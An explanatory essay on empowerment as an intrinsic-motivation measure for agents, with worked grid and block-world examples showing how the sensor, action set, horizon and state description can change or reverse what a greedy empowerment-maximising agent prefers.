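# How body, actions, time horizon and state description change what an empowerment-maximising agent does

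## What does empowerment measure, and what must be fixed before it can be computed?

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much influence an agent could exert on the world, counting only influence that the agent can later sense. It is measured in bits. An agent here is anything that acts and senses, such as an animal, a robot or a program that moves through a simulated grid. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure as a way to give agents preferences without giving them a task.

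Designers of artificial agents usually write a new reward function, a rule that scores each situation as better or worse, for each task. An agent that maximises empowerment does not use one. It moves towards situations in which its actions could make more difference to what it senses afterwards. Klyubin and colleagues summarise the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They compare it with the board game Othello, where a player with more legal moves tends to be better off even before knowing which move to make. Researchers have since applied empowerment to simulated robots and to the learning of skills. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines it as a candidate measure of the power that people keep when AI systems act alongside them.

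### From an action to a sensor reading

The definition starts from a loop in which the agent acts, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the agent's next sensor reading, on which the agent may base its next action. Only influence that reaches the sensor counts. *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a person who can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. A neurosurgeon could observe the firing, but the control adds nothing to the person's empowerment because they never perceive the result and so cannot know of it.

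Two ideas from communication theory turn the loop into a number. The first is mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another. Take a panel with two buttons and a lamp, where the left button makes the lamp red and the right button makes it green. If someone presses each button half of the time, the colour of the lamp settles one yes-or-no question about which button they pressed, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp lights up at random, it is 0 bits. In symbols,

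I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the sensor reading beforehand and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Mutual information depends on how often someone presses each button. If they always press the left one, the mutual information is zero even when the panel works. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can produce, so it does not depend on how often each button is actually pressed. A working panel has a capacity of 1 bit. If the lamp shows the wrong colour 11 per cent of the time, the capacity falls to about half a bit.

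The maximisation makes a large difference when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and one leads to another. If the agent picks uniformly at random, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, as if its choice hardly mattered. The capacity is 1 bit, which is correct for an agent with two real options.

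### The definition, and what it counts

Fix a state r of the world and a number of steps n. The agent carries out n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and then reads its sensor once. Call that reading S′. The n-step empowerment of the state r is

E(r) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | r)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on whole action sequences, so the calculation treats each sequence as a single action.

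The conditioning on r is easy to overlook. Suppose the wires behind the panel are crossed on half of all days. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment on any given day, whether or not the wires are crossed. If the calculation combines both kinds of day, each button gives red half the time and green half the time, and the capacity is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, the standard survey of the early work, distinguish this general value from the state-dependent one. Only the state-dependent value can guide an agent, as *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* also notes, because a single value for the whole world gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

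In a deterministic world the formula reduces to counting. Each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading, so nothing remains uncertain once the sequence is known, and H(S′ | A) is zero. The mutual information is then simply H(S′). Entropy over N possible readings is largest when all N are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing evenly among those. As Salge and colleagues show, the result is

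E(r) = log₂ N

where N is the number of different sensor readings that the agent can bring about. Two sequences that end in the same reading count once.

Klyubin and colleagues worked this out for an unbounded square grid. At each step, the agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or wait, and its sensor gives its position. In n steps it can reach any cell at most n moves away and end there, because waiting uses up spare steps. There are 4k cells k moves away, so the number of reachable cells, including the starting cell, is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1.

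| Steps | Action sequences | Cells the agent can end in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | log₂ 221 = 7.79 bits |

The number of sequences grows much faster than the empowerment because most sequences are different routes to the same cells. Researchers often draw the empowerment of every state as a map. The map of the open grid is flat because empowerment is the same in every cell, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere. The agent prefers some places to others only when they differ in the outcomes it can reach from them, as they do in a maze or near a box that it can push.

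When actions have uncertain results, counting outcomes is not enough, because the possible outcomes of different action sequences overlap. Empowerment is then usually computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probability on every sequence, compares each sequence's outcomes with the average over all sequences, shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most from that average, and repeats until the value settles. Jung and colleagues give a small example in which the agent has two distinct options but most long sequences end in a trap. Over five steps, weighting all 32 sequences equally yields information equivalent to only 1.14 distinct outcomes. Maximising the information gives the trapped sequences little weight and recovers the value of 2.

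### From a map to behaviour

A number for each state does not yet tell an agent what to do. The common link is a greedy rule. At each time step the agent works out which state each available action would lead to, computes the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action with the highest value. If an action can lead to several states, the agent averages over them. It picks the action a that maximises

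Σ p(r′ | r, a) · E(r′)

where r′ runs over the possible next states.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, used this rule to balance a pole hinged on top of a cart, although nobody had specified balancing as a goal. The controller looked only a short way ahead, one step for the action and ten further steps for the empowerment of the resulting state. Such results are not guaranteed in general. Salge and colleagues point out that climbing the local slope of the empowerment map need not maximise the empowerment that an agent collects over time. In their pendulum simulation, the agent sometimes has to move to a state of lower empowerment, because a moving pendulum cannot stay where it is and every state within reach scores lower.

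The action sequences used to compute the score are hypothetical. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution that achieves the capacity differs from the one the agent follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise use the maximising distribution only to score a state, not to predict behaviour. An agent would follow that distribution only if it aimed to send as much information as possible to its own sensor.

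In a one-step calculation on the grid, a cell beside a wall has four possible outcomes, because moving into the wall leaves the agent in place, so the cell scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the wall is instead a cliff, and the agent can do nothing once it reaches the bottom, falling is a fifth distinguishable outcome. The cell then scores log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the same as open ground. The greedy agent never steps over the edge, because the state at the bottom has zero empowerment, but the fall still counts towards the cell's score.

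The standard controller for continuous systems probes the dynamics with small virtual actions around doing nothing, then derives the real action separately from the slope of the map. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* that this split obscures the connection between the score and the behaviour. Their version uses a single distribution both to probe the dynamics and to choose the real action. The planner shifts the distribution's centre to find trajectories with high empowerment, and the agent executes the first action of the plan. Using their version, a simulated hopping robot recovered from a fall, which the standard controller failed to do. The test also changed the optimisation method, so it does not isolate the effect of merging the distributions.

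"Maximising empowerment" can refer to either of two quantities. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the influence that its actual policy (its rule for choosing actions) exerts. Someone who always presses the left button has a potential empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of zero. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) states more generally that the information a policy actually sends is a lower bound on empowerment, which is a property of the state, the dynamics and the available actions.

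An agent behaves differently depending on whether it maximises potential or effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks high potential empowerment goes to the top, where the most routes are open. An agent trained for high effective empowerment learns distinct skills and uses them, so it goes down the hill in different directions. Much recent work on skill learning maximises effective empowerment, sometimes under the name "empowerment". The 2005 definition is of potential empowerment, and "empowerment" without a qualifier refers to that.

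### Committing in advance or reacting on the way

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to all n actions at the start. In a closed-loop calculation, later actions may depend on what the agent senses in between. The panel with crossed wires shows how much the two values can differ. Suppose the wiring is set at random during the first step, an indicator then shows which way it is set, and the agent presses a button in the second step. Only the final colour of the lamp counts as the reading. An agent that must choose its button at the start cannot influence the colour, so its open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. An agent that can check the indicator first can produce whichever colour it chooses, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

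The closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value, because a closed-loop policy can ignore the sensor. The two are equal in a deterministic world with a known starting state, because the agent can work out in advance everything it would observe. Open-loop calculation is much simpler and was the natural choice for early work on mazes and grids. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios.

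This expectation looks too optimistic for highly random worlds. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world in which an agent that acts blindly at the centre is more likely to be reset the longer its action sequence. Open-loop calculation puts the highest empowerment inside a corridor in one corner, whereas under closed-loop calculation the agent prefers the centre. The example shows that the choice between open-loop and closed-loop calculation can change where an agent prefers to be, but the environment was built for the purpose, so it does not show how common such cases are.

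### The claim of universality

Klyubin and colleagues presented empowerment as an alternative to designing and adjusting utility functions case by case. They called it universal because it is defined for any agent, whatever its sensors and actuators, and can be computed without naming a task or saying what any action or state means. In their view, sugar around a bacterium, status among chimpanzees and money in a bank account were special cases of this one quantity. In 2008 they restated that the definition, which is derived from the agent's loop of action and sensing, takes the same form in every scenario.

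Empowerment is defined for any system in which actions affect sensor readings with some probability, because any such system has a channel capacity. It is a separate hypothesis that seeking high empowerment helps organisms to survive and artificial agents to do sensible things, and Salge and colleagues accept that the work up to 2013 does not settle it.

Computing empowerment requires deciding which differences between outcomes count. Klyubin and colleagues, who introduced the measure, ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. They let the agent's own perception decide, which works for an animal with given senses. For an artificial agent, someone has to choose what the sensor variable includes.

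### What the designer has to choose

In the 2008 cart-and-pole experiment, for example, Klyubin and colleagues gave the agent no goal, but they still had to make all of the following choices before they could compute its empowerment.

| Setting | What it determines | Choice for the cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action set | The actions available at each step of the calculation | Push the cart left or push it right |
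| Sensor | The variables that carry the effect at the end | The angle of the pole only |
| Horizon | The number of actions before the reading | 10, which gives 1,024 sequences |
| State description | The resolution, units and coordinates of the state | The angle, divided into 101 equal bins |
| Noise level | How easily two outcomes blur into one | A cluster of 625 slightly different starting states |
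| Action limit | The strength of the actions | 10 newtons in either direction |

The last two rows matter mainly for continuous variables. Without noise, an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single reading, so its empowerment could be infinite.

Some papers define these settings differently. Klyubin and colleagues allow a sequence of sensor states, or the agent's memory, to replace the single sensor reading. A 2025 version by Abel and colleagues, described in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), specifies one time window for the actions and another for the observations. Ji and colleagues replace the fixed number of steps with a discount factor g, which gives an average horizon of about 1/(1 − g) steps, or about 20 steps when g is 0.95. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor is a matrix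 that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) adds a budget and allows only action sequences that fit within it from the start. When other agents are present, their behaviour is also part of the channel, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute a person's empowerment for a given policy of the robot beside them.

Little theory exists on how to make these choices. Jung and colleagues report that the horizon, the length of a time step and the amount of noise depend on one another, and that they knew no better way to set them than trial and error in each domain. Salge and colleagues describe the formalism as having the same structure nearly everywhere, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters", but they also observe that the choices in applying it can affect the outcome. Whether the parameters are minor is an empirical question. Designers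 apply the same formula to different channels, and an agent's preferences could depend as much on the channel's settings as on the agent's world.

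## How can one changed setting reverse what the agent prefers?

In an invented two-room world small enough to work through by hand, changing any one of several settings reverses the agent's preference. The agent must go through one of two doors, which then locks behind it permanently. One door leads to a workshop, a single cell with three lamps that start off. The other leads to the closed end of an empty corridor that is too long for the agent to reach the far end within its horizon.

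The agent has six actions. It can flip any one of the three lamps with its gripper, step one cell in either direction, or wait. Flipping has no effect in the corridor because the lamps are out of reach, and stepping has no effect in the workshop because there is nowhere to go. The sensor gives the agent's position and the state of every lamp. Nothing happens at random, so the empowerment of each place is again log₂ N, where N is the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach there. Under the greedy rule, the agent goes through the door to the place with the larger N.

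### Counting the outcomes

In one step, an agent in the workshop can leave all three lamps dark or light any one of them, which makes 4 outcomes. With two steps it can also light any pair, which makes 7. A third step adds the pattern with all three lit, which makes 8. Longer horizons add no more, because three lamps have only 2³ = 8 patterns. In the corridor, the agent can reach any cell from the closed end up to n cells away in n steps, which makes n + 1 outcomes.

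The workshop therefore has more empowerment at every horizon up to 6 steps. At 6 steps, it offers 8 outcomes and the corridor offers 7. At 7 steps both offer 8 outcomes, or 3 bits, so the greedy rule ranks them equally. From 8 steps onwards the corridor has more empowerment. Its lead grows slowly because, as Klyubin and colleagues note, empowerment in a grid world grows only logarithmically with the horizon. At 100 steps the corridor has 6.66 bits and the workshop still has 3.

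At a horizon of 5 steps, the workshop has 3 bits of empowerment and the corridor has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The next examples keep this horizon and change one other setting at a time.

- If the sensor gives only the agent's location, every action in the workshop produces the same reading. The workshop falls to 0 bits and the corridor keeps its 2.58.
- If the agent has no gripper, the lamps never change, and the values are again 0 and 2.58 bits.
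- If the agent can take steps of up to two cells, it can reach 2n + 1 cells in the corridor. That is 11 cells at this horizon, or 3.46 bits, and the corridor wins.
- If the state description records position in blocks of four cells, starting from the closed end, the six reachable cells fall into only two blocks. The corridor drops to 1 bit and the workshop wins by more than before.
- If the sensor gives only the number of lit lamps, the workshop has 4 outcomes, or 2 bits, and the corridor wins.

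The same counts for every horizon give the following results.

| Change | Workshop outcomes at 1, 2 and 3 or more steps | Corridor outcomes at n steps | Workshop wins | Tie | Corridor wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 7, 8 | n + 1 | n = 1 to 6 | n = 7 | n = 8 and above |
| Location-only sensor | 1, 1, 1 | n + 1 | never | never | always |
| No gripper | 1, 1, 1 | n + 1 | never | never | always |
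| Steps of up to two cells | 4, 7, 8 | 2n + 1 | n = 1 to 3 | never | n = 4 and above |
| Position in blocks of four | 4, 7, 8 | n/4 rounded down, plus 1 | n = 1 to 27 | n = 28 to 31 | n = 32 and above |
| Number of lit lamps only | 2, 3, 4 | n + 1 | never | n = 1 to 3 | n = 4 and above |

With a horizon of 10 steps, the agent prefers the corridor under the original settings. If the state description instead records the corridor's cells in blocks of four, the agent goes to the workshop, even though the rooms and its body are unchanged.

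The rows for the location-only sensor and the missing gripper are identical. Someone watching the agent choose the corridor could not tell whether it was unable to move the lamps or its designer had left them out of the calculation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) made a similar omission in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. They let an agent use all of its sensors to work out its current situation, but counted only its location at the end of each action sequence. They point out that this restriction makes the agent seek influence over its future location. Their main experiments, like others on horizons and sensors, changed the agent's settings in richer worlds than this one.

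The table compares only the two states the agent can enter first. With the original settings and a horizon of 5, the agent chooses the workshop, worth 3 bits, over the closed end of the corridor, worth 2.58 bits. If it had entered the corridor and walked five cells along it, it could have reached 11 cells from there, which is worth 3.46 bits. The greedy agent therefore loses access to a state with higher empowerment than the workshop.

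### Why taking something away can change the order

Of the five changes, one removes actions by taking away the gripper, and three make the sensor reading less detailed. Changes of these kinds can never raise the empowerment of any state, provided the agent still knows which state it starts in.

Removing an action from the action set cannot increase empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over probability distributions on action sequences, and removing an action leaves fewer distributions to choose from. Any distribution over the remaining sequences was already available before, with probability zero on every sequence that contains the removed action.

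For the sensor, let S be the original reading and T a coarser one that depends on S alone, such as the number of lit lamps. Let A be the action sequence. The chain rule of information theory splits the information that A gives about both readings together, and it can do so in either order:

I(A; S, T) = I(A; S) + I(A; T | S) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T)

The term I(A; T | S) is the information about T that A still provides once S is known. It is zero, because S already settles T. The term I(A; S | T) cannot be negative. It follows that

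I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S)

A sensor reading computed from the state cannot carry more information about the agent's actions than the full state does. This holds for every way of choosing the actions, including the best one, and it also holds for noisy readings, as long as the noise is unrelated to the action. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and lecture notes such as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* derive it. In terms of the sensor matrix from *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the identity matrix gives the original measure on the full state, and deleting rows from it can lower the result but never raise it.

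A designer may well change the actions and the sensor together. Shariat, Hoogsteder-Riera and Tomamichel (2026), in *Monotonicity of the Rényi channel capacity under non-signaling assisted channel simulation*, prove a much more general version that covers this case. If someone can imitate one channel by processing the input and output of another, the imitation never has a higher capacity than the channel used to make it. This holds even if the processing at the two ends is correlated, as long as no message bypasses that channel.

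Neither proof shows that every state loses the same amount, and unequal losses can reverse a preference. If the workshop leads the corridor, a change reverses their order when the workshop's loss exceeds the corridor's by more than that lead. At 5 steps the workshop leads by 0.42 bits. When only the number of lit lamps is recorded, the workshop loses 1 bit and the corridor loses nothing, so the corridor overtakes it. At 3 steps the workshop leads by exactly 1 bit and loses 1 bit, so the two tie.

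Under this rule, a state with zero empowerment stays at zero after any removal or coarsening, so it can tie with another state but never overtake it. Conversely, additions can never lower a state's empowerment. The longer stride adds actions, and in this example it raises only the corridor's empowerment.

Many pairs of settings are not related in this way. A sensor that gives only the lamps is neither coarser nor finer than one that gives only the location, because neither reading can be worked out from the other. With the lamp sensor, the corridor has 0 bits of empowerment and the workshop has more at every horizon, but with the location sensor, the corridor has more at every horizon. The data-processing inequality doesn't constrain how a state's value changes between incomparable sensors like these.

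The rule also does not always apply to the horizon. In the example, a longer horizon cannot lower empowerment, because the agent can wait during the extra step and end with the same reading. That argument fails if the world changes while the agent waits.

Empowerment also depends on which starting states the agent can tell apart. If the panel with two buttons and a lamp is dead on half of all days, and the lamp then stays dark, an agent that can tell which kind of day it is has 1 bit of empowerment on working days and 0 bits on the others. An agent whose state description does not distinguish them has 0.5 bits every day, because half of its presses produce a colour and the colour identifies the button. The coarser description therefore raises the value of a dead panel from 0 to 0.5 bits. However, it cannot raise the average over the states it merges, a result that Salge and colleagues give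 in their survey.

The reversals would remain if Shannon's capacity were replaced with another Rényi capacity, because every entry in the table would stay the same. Shariat and colleagues work with this family of capacities, which engineers use to describe how quickly transmission errors become rare. Each one measures how far the possible outcomes lie from the single distribution that best represents them all. For N outcomes that are each certain once the action is known, that distance is log₂ N for every member of the family.

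### Changes that make no difference

Renaming the sensor readings is one change that has no effect on empowerment, provided that different readings keep different names. For example, the agent could record the three lamps as a number from 0 to 7, or its position as a distance from the starting cell instead of from the end wall. The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice. Empowerment cannot rise because the new reading depends only on the old one, and it cannot fall because the old reading can be recovered from the new one. This result applies to the finished reading, after any noise has entered. Changing the units of a continuous variable before a fixed amount of noise enters can change empowerment.

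Duplicate actions have no effect either. A second switch for each lamp in the workshop adds more action sequences but no new outcomes. An action that picks at random among existing ones also has no effect. If the panel with two buttons gains a third that presses one of the other two at random, with equal probability, the capacity remains 1 bit.

To prove this, we can replace each use of the new action with the existing action it duplicates, or with a random draw from the actions it mixes. This leaves the probabilities of the readings unchanged. The new action therefore affects the reading only through actions the agent already had, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot convey more information than they do. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) gives an exact test for when two lists of inputs can replace each other in this way. Each input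 has a probability distribution over the possible outputs. The test discards every distribution that is a mixture of others, and the lists are interchangeable if the same set of distributions remains for both.

The agent's wait action is redundant by this test. Taking a step in the workshop has the same effect as waiting, and so does trying to flip a lamp in the corridor. Deleting "wait" from the action set would not change the table.

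Two actions are duplicates only if they have the same effect on the world, not just the same next sensor reading. Picking up a key and standing still give the same location reading after one step, but if there is a locked door nearby, they may lead to different locations after three.

Nasser (2017) studies the general form of these equivalences in *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels*. In Shannon's ordering, one channel contains another if random processing at both ends of the first can make it imitate the second, and two channels are equivalent if each contains the other. By the result of Shariat and colleagues, equivalent channels have equal capacity. At a horizon of 7 steps, the workshop and the corridor are equivalent in this sense because each lets the agent select one of eight readings without error. They differ only in what the readings are called and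 in how many action sequences lead to each. A designer who would rather have the agent control lamps than locations cannot express that preference through empowerment at this horizon without changing a setting.

### How much can one more sensor variable change?

Adding a variable to the sensor can reverse a preference, but only a limited one. Suppose that the new variable V can take k different values. By the chain rule,

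I(A; S, V) = I(A; S) + I(A; V | S) ≤ I(A; S) + log₂ k

because no variable with k values can carry more than log₂ k bits. Taking the best choice of actions on each side shows that the empowerment of a state rises by at most log₂ k. By the data-processing inequality it does not fall. If one state gains nothing and another gains the full amount, the difference between them shifts by log₂ k. A larger gap than that cannot reverse, and a gap of exactly that size can at most become a tie.

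The example reaches this limit. With a location-only sensor, the corridor leads the workshop by log₂(n + 1) bits. Adding the three lamps gives the sensor a variable with 8 values, which can shift the difference by at most 3 bits. At 8 steps the corridor leads by 3.17 bits, so it must still win, and we can conclude this without counting lamp patterns. At 7 steps the lead is exactly 3 bits, and the result is a tie. At shorter horizons the bound allows a reversal but does not guarantee one, and in this example the workshop wins at all of them.

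A similar bound limits how much empowerment coarsening can remove. If a coarser description merges at most m readings into any one, the lost detail has at most m values, so no state loses more than log₂ m bits. Blocks of four cells can therefore remove at most 2 bits from the corridor. From 32 steps on, the corridor leads the workshop by more than 2 bits, so the blocks can no longer reverse the order. This is also where the corridor starts to win in the table.

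A variable that the agent cannot influence can still raise its empowerment if the agent senses it. Salge, Glackin and Polani write in the 2014 paper that the calculation can safely leave out aspects of the world beyond the agent's influence. This is correct in a deterministic world like theirs, because such a variable has only one possible final value, whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that chance sets the wiring of the two-button panel after the agent has committed to a button. If the agent senses only the colour of the lamp, its empowerment is 0 bits. Now add an indicator that shows how the wires were set. The agent has no influence over the indicator, but the colour and the indicator together reveal which button it pressed, so its empowerment rises to 1 bit. This is the largest increase that the bound allows for an indicator with two values, log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

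The bound is loose for sensors with many possible readings. A single greyscale pixel with 256 levels allows a shift of up to 8 bits, which is more than an agent's empowerment on the open grid over ten steps. A small camera image allows a shift of hundreds of bits.

The empowerment gained from a new action has no comparable limit that holds at every horizon. In a deterministic world, one new action adds at most one new outcome over a single step. Over many steps, the agent can repeat the new action and combine it with the others. An agent that can only wait at the end of the corridor has 0 bits of empowerment at every horizon. If it gains a single action, a step away from the wall, it has log₂(n + 1) bits over n steps, which grows without limit as n increases if the corridor is long enough.

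## How do the agent's body and its list of actions change its behaviour?

Giving an agent one more action can increase its empowerment by an amount that grows without limit as the horizon gets longer. Changing the agent's body can matter as much, even if its list of actions stays the same, because an action's effect depends on the body that carries it out. For example, a command to move north takes an agent up a step only if its body can climb it.

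Salge and colleagues point out in their survey that even if an agent's body changed completely, one could still compute a comparable empowerment value. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a property of the embodied agent and its environment together.

### Three bodies in one block world

The most direct test of the body's effect is a 2014 experiment in which Salge and colleagues put simulated agents with three different bodies into copies of a world inspired by the computer game Minecraft. The world was three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the lowest five levels. Each agent started in the middle of the surface.

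On each turn an agent could move in one of the four compass directions, interact with one of the six adjacent cells, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. That makes 12 actions. Interacting with a cell picks up the block there if the agent is carrying nothing, and puts the carried block down if the cell is empty. An agent can carry one block at a time. The bodies differed as follows:

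- The climbing agent steps up onto a block in its way if the cell above that block is empty. It falls one level per turn when there is nothing beneath it.
- The non-climbing agent has the same 12 actions and falls in the same way, but any block in its way stops it.
- The flying agent does not fall, and it has two further actions, moving up and moving down. Blocks stop it in every direction.

All three agents used the same controller, which followed the greedy rule with a horizon of 15 steps. There are about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, so the controller tried 1,000 random ones from each candidate state and counted the different locations where they ended. Changes to the blocks did not count as outcomes, so an agent had no reason to build anything unless building let it reach more cells.

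After 1,000 turns the three worlds looked different. The climbing agent usually dug down first, then used the blocks it had dug out to build a staircase to the upper levels. The hole also worked as a staircase, so the agent could move quickly between the bottom of the world and the top. The flying agent cleared a shaft down the middle. Taking the block beneath it, moving down and destroying the block took three turns per level, but afterwards it could pass through that level in one. It often left the corner columns standing, because it would have lost more by leaving the middle than it gained by removing them. The non-climbing agent usually stayed where it was and changed almost nothing.

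Salge and colleagues observe that someone who saw only the finished blocks could work out how the agent moves. This inference works because the three agents shared every other setting. In the two-room world, an agent without a gripper and an agent whose sensor left out the lamps made identical choices, so behaviour alone does not always identify the body.

They also tested whether each agent had improved the world in general or only for itself, by calculating at every turn how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same position. The climbing agent's empowerment rose until about turn 700, when it settled at the top of its staircase. The other two bodies had less empowerment in the finished world, although the half-built world also suited the flying agent at times, such as between turns 500 and 600. The flying agent's shaft suited the flying agent best. The non-climbing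 agent had the least empowerment in most of the worlds, and even the world it had shaped itself gave it less than it gave the other two.

The rules of the block world explain most of this pattern. The climbing agent can copy anything the non-climbing agent does, because it can choose to do nothing wherever a block would stop the non-climbing agent. It can therefore reach at least as many cells from every state, so the non-climbing agent cannot score higher in any world built from these blocks, except through sampling error.

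The climbing agent and the flying agent can each make moves that the other cannot match in the same number of turns. On a staircase, the climbing agent moves one cell across and one cell up in a single turn, while the flying agent needs two. Only the flying agent can rise in an empty shaft. Each body reaches more cells than the other in some worlds, and each agent built a world that favours its own body.

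Salge and colleagues describe the runs behind their published worlds and curves as representative or typical, but do not report how often each body produced its characteristic structure. The agents also had an exact model of a tiny, fully predictable world, so the experiment isolates the effect of the body but does not show how much of that effect would remain if the agents had to learn about their world.

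### Why the non-climbing agent never digs

The non-climbing agent stays on the surface even though its score depends heavily on the ground beneath. Within 11 steps, it can reach the nine cells of the surface level and, by digging, any of the 45 cells below, for a total of 54 cells, or 5.75 bits. Once it digs down one level, it can never come back up, so it can reach only the 45 lower cells, or 5.49 bits. Digging would lower its score, so under the greedy rule it does not dig. The sampled scores in the experiment would have been lower than these exact values, because random sequences seldom reach the deep corners.

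The agent's empowerment therefore counts 54 cells, although the agent will only ever visit nine. Similarly, the empowerment of a cell beside a cliff includes the outcome of falling, although the greedy agent never takes that fall.

Salge and colleagues mention a proposed remedy called sustainable empowerment, from a 2009 paper by Kim and Polani. It counts only states from which the agent could return to where it started, possibly by a different route. The non-climbing agent would then score log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits on the surface, which describes the space it actually uses much better.

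In this world, however, the remedy would also remove the agent's reason to stay on the surface. At the bottom of a hole, the agent can still visit all nine cells of its new level by moving earth and putting it back afterwards. Its sustainable empowerment there is again log₂ 9, so digging and staying tie. The 2014 controller breaks ties at random, so with this measure it would eventually dig down. Without the remedy, the agent avoids this irreversible move because it counts cells that it never visits.

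### Death and the lava bridge

In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided a slightly larger world in two, and the agent started on the smaller side. Salge and colleagues used only the climbing agent from this point on. An agent that comes next to lava dies, and its move commands then have no effect. The researchers did not add a penalty for dying or change the controller.

Nearly every agent built a bridge at once. It took an earth block from one cell away from the stream, because taking a closer one would have dropped it beside the lava. It then placed the block over the middle of the stream and walked across.

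The greedy rule chooses only the next action, but it can still lead the agent to build a bridge because the score takes 15-step sequences into account. Before the agent picks up a block, some of these sequences already reach the far side by picking one up, placing it and crossing. Once the agent is holding the block, those sequences have a step to spare, which the agent can use to go further on the other side. Picking up the block therefore raises the score, and placing it raises the score again. If the horizon were too short to include the crossing, the block would offer no such gain.

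A dead agent has zero empowerment because all its action sequences lead to one outcome, and log₂ 1 = 0. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about terminal states in general: a state has zero empowerment if every action leads back to it. No agent died in about 50 further trials in which lava gradually spread over the ground.

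This result depends on how the designer models death. The lava agents avoided death because their world model included no return from it. Many training environments restart an agent after it dies, which Christov-Moore and colleagues distinguish from an ending after which the agent does not continue. If the agent's world model included a restart, dying would return it to the starting position and the empowerment available there, so a greedy agent in a cramped corner might prefer to die.

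### An agent that cannot wait

A much smaller change to the list of actions can also remove a preference. Some grid worlds let the agent wait and others do not. Klyubin and colleagues included waiting in their 2005 grid, while Belikov describes a grid world with only up, down, left and right. In a single paper, Salge and colleagues illustrate the definition of empowerment on a grid with four moves and also use block-world agents that can choose to do nothing.

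In a large grid with one long straight wall, an agent that walks into the wall stays in its cell. The sensor gives the agent's position after exactly n steps. If the agent can wait, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells from open ground. Beside the wall, it cannot reach the n rows on the far side, which contain 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² of those cells, so (n + 1)² remain. With a horizon of 5 steps, the agent can reach 61 cells from open ground and 36 from beside the wall.

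Without the wait action, the agent can reach (n + 1)² cells from both places. The table gives the numbers for five steps.

| Cells between the agent and the wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable cells with a wait action | 36 | 45 | 52 | 57 | 60 | 61 |
| Reachable cells without a wait action | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A greedy agent that can wait walks away from the wall until five cells lie between them. Without the wait action, empowerment is the same in every cell, so the agent has no reason to prefer one cell over another.

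If open ground is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that has to move changes colour with every step, so after n steps it can only be on cells of one colour. The cells it can reach form a square standing on its corner, with n + 1 cells along each side, which gives (n + 1)² cells.

To find the cells that an agent near the wall can reach, we can extend the grid past the wall and then fold it along the wall like a sheet of paper. The first row behind the wall lands on the first row in front of it, the second row on the second, and so on. Every walk on the extended grid becomes a possible walk on the walled grid, and a step across the fold becomes a bump that leaves the agent in place. Conversely, every walk on the walled grid unfolds into a walk on the extended one. The agent can therefore reach the same cells as on the extended grid, folded over.

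The agent can reach (n + 1)² cells in n steps at every distance from the wall, because the fold never puts two reachable cells on top of each other. Two cells that meet in the fold lie in the same column, an odd number of rows apart, so they have opposite chessboard colours. The agent can only be on one colour after n steps, so it can reach at most one of the two.

The wait action is redundant beside the wall, in the previous section's sense, because bumping into the wall has the same effect. In the open there is nothing to bump into, so waiting adds 25 reachable cells over five steps. With only one wall, the preference for open ground, a standard illustration of empowerment, comes entirely from this difference. A corner between two walls is worse than open ground with or without a wait action, because the agent can reach only 21 cells from it in five steps.

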